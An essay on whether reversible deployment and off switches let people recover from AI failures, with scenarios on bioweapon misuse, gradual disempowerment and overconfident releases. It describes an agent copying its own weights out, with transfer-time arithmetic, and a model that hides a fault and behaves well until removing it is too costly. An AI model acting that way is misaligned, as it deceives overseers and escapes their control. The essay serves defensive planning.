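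*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a response to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that developers may be able to avoid one enormous leap in capability. People would first build AI agents that reliably follow instructions on research tasks lasting about a year. Those agents would build slightly more capable successors, check them and hand the work over to them. Each generation would face only a small change in capability, and the effort available for checking would grow as capability did. The book argues that an AI capable of solving alignment would already be too dangerous to trust. The approach also depends on the first agents being trustworthy, because if they are hiding bad intentions, they could pass them on to their successors.

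Marks calls his disagreement with Yudkowsky quantitative and says the essay doesn't settle it, which seems right. The space probes show that careful preparation can fall short, but not how far short it will fall for AI. Much depends on whether all the safeguards have to work or one is enough. Suppose developers have ten safeguards, each with an independent 90% chance of still working on a much more capable system. If all ten have to work, the chance of success is only 35%. If one is enough, the chance of failure is one in ten billion. But the safeguards may not fail independently, because a system looking for ways around them could defeat several with the same trick.

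### What another try requires

Reversible deployment gives people another try after a failure if somebody notices the failure, somebody with authority orders a halt, and the halt reaches every copy before the harm is permanent. It doesn't make the model safer to begin with.

Suppose each condition has a 90% chance of being met once the earlier ones have been. People then recover from about 66% of failures, so on average they recover from about two before one they can't undo. At 99% for each condition, they recover from about 24. These calculations assume that failures are similar. They don't apply to a failure that disables the ability to halt the system, as the Viking update disabled the antenna.

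Detection may be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that help monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

### A fault that people notice within days

Suppose electricity companies use AI agents to schedule maintenance, and an update makes the agents take too many power stations offline at once. After two days, engineers notice that reserves are low. They tell the developer, which restores the previous version for every customer that evening. A few towns lose power for several hours.

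Reversible deployment works well here. The fault could have caused a disaster if it had lasted into a cold winter, so rolling back the deployment may have prevented one. The developer also learns to test how its agents behave when many companies use them together.

Many dangerous failures could be like this, including ones that begin small and get worse or spread. But Yudkowsky already accepts that people can survive such failures.

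### A fast attack with permanent effects

Suppose someone uses a hosted model over several weeks to help create a contagious virus, and releases it. The developer finds out only after patients fall ill. It can withdraw the model within minutes, which may stop a second attacker but does not help people already infected. Filters, checks on customers and limits on what the model knows have to stop this attack before it starts.

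If an AI system copied itself elsewhere, that could be just as hard to undo. A ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transmit a trillion weights, or about two terabytes, in 27 minutes. OpenAI's staff took two and a half hours to stop the agent in the September 2026 incident. In that time, an agent with access to its own weights and such a connection could have sent out five complete copies.

A developer can delay this harm from becoming permanent by limiting outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights. At 100 megabits per second, one copy takes about 44 hours, which would have given the staff who were too slow in September plenty of time. The limit has to be in place beforehand, and the model must not be able to change it.

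### A model that behaves well until removing it costs too much

The third case is a model that passes every test and every stage of its rollout. Over three years, hospitals, banks and government offices come to rely on it, and most let their fallbacks lapse. Then investigators find signs that it has been secretly favouring some companies in government contracts. The developer could turn it off in a minute, but hospitals would have to cancel operations and banks would have to stop payments. So ministers ask for more evidence, and the model keeps running while they wait.

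The model may have had the fault all along without showing it, or it may have behaved well because people could still easily remove it. In the second case, a staged rollout is falsely reassuring. The rule of three assumes that failures are about as likely in later use as in the trial, so a million clean conversations are no evidence about a model that would misbehave only once it had become too hard to withdraw.

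Fallbacks and regular drills help more here than a faster halt, because they limit the disruption caused by removing a model. They may also prevent a critical try. Carlsmith wants the rest of the world to stay strong enough to stop any single agent, and a country whose hospitals and banks can run without a particular model is better able to do that. These fallbacks must not depend on other copies of the same model, or on another model with the same hidden aims.

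### Losing control slowly

In each of these cases there is a particular model to withdraw. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that wouldn't need a takeover attempt or a sudden jump in capability. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work. A government that relies on income tax, for example, has a reason to keep its citizens productive and reasonably content. If it relied on taxes from AI companies instead, it would have less reason to do so.

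Competition pushes each organisation towards this outcome. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to a faster rival that doesn't. People also stop learning a skill once they expect AI to take over the work, so human ability can decline before AI is good enough to replace it. Trying to fix one part of the problem may make another worse. For example, government support for people who have lost their jobs makes them dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

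*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as having no single agent or defining event behind it. Each AI system could follow its instructions perfectly throughout, so a rule such as "withdraw the model if it gives dangerous advice" would never apply. Withdrawing one model would achieve little anyway, because its users would move to another, as the Pentagon did after it removed Claude.

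A staff cut that is easy for one bank to reverse becomes hard to reverse when many banks need to do it at the same time. A bank that has cut its fraud team from 40 analysts to eight may reasonably expect to hire 32 people in an emergency. If a hundred banks have made the same cut, they will need 3,200 at once, and the people they want will have moved to other work.

People can rely heavily on AI without being disempowered. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people can delegate a great deal and still keep the right to decide, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent when they no longer have a realistic way to restore their influence. This suggests a trigger for intervention that doesn't depend on an incident. A government could test each year what share of hospitals, banks and power companies can run for a week without AI,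 and require them to rebuild their fallbacks if that share drops below, say, 80%.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue to help pay for human work. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and countries that give up the benefits of AI may fall behind those that don't. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the gradual loss of human influence.

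*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. A war, a recession or a serious AI accident could slow it and give people a reason to reconsider. But an interruption would help only if people could still do the work without AI. Otherwise it would feel like an outage, and they would want the AI back as soon as possible.

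### Whether an off switch encourages riskier releases

Yudkowsky imagines engineers who boast that their space probe isn't really out of reach because it has an antenna for software updates. He doubts that such people would have even a 10% chance of landing it. AI developers could make the same mistake by worrying less about everything else because they can halt a system quickly.

Being able to withdraw a model justifies some extra risk, but a developer that overestimates its chance of catching harm in time may release a model too early.

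Other fields provide some evidence that people approve things they would otherwise refuse when they expect to be able to reverse the decision. The FDA approves some drugs sooner because it can withdraw them later, yet Makena stayed on sale for four years after its confirmatory trial failed. The permit for the Stocamine waste site described the storage as reversible, but most of the waste is still there. The permit shows how easily people can promise a reversal they have never tried, though it doesn't prove that anyone would have refused the site without that promise.

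Evidence from AI developers is mixed on whether an off switch makes them overconfident. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra despite having an off switch. It gave outsiders access to GPT-6 Astra three days after confirming that the model had critical hacking abilities, but it was also relying on other safeguards, so this isn't clear evidence of too much confidence in the off switch. Researchers could test whether such confidence matters by asking safety staff to judge the same hypothetical release with and without a way to halt it quickly, and comparing how much other evidence of safety they demand.

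Developers can guard against overconfidence by identifying which dangers they could stop in time if they withdrew the system. They can rely on a rollback they have practised to correct a faulty maintenance schedule. But if a release could lead to a virus or a stolen copy of the weights, they should judge it as if they could not withdraw it.
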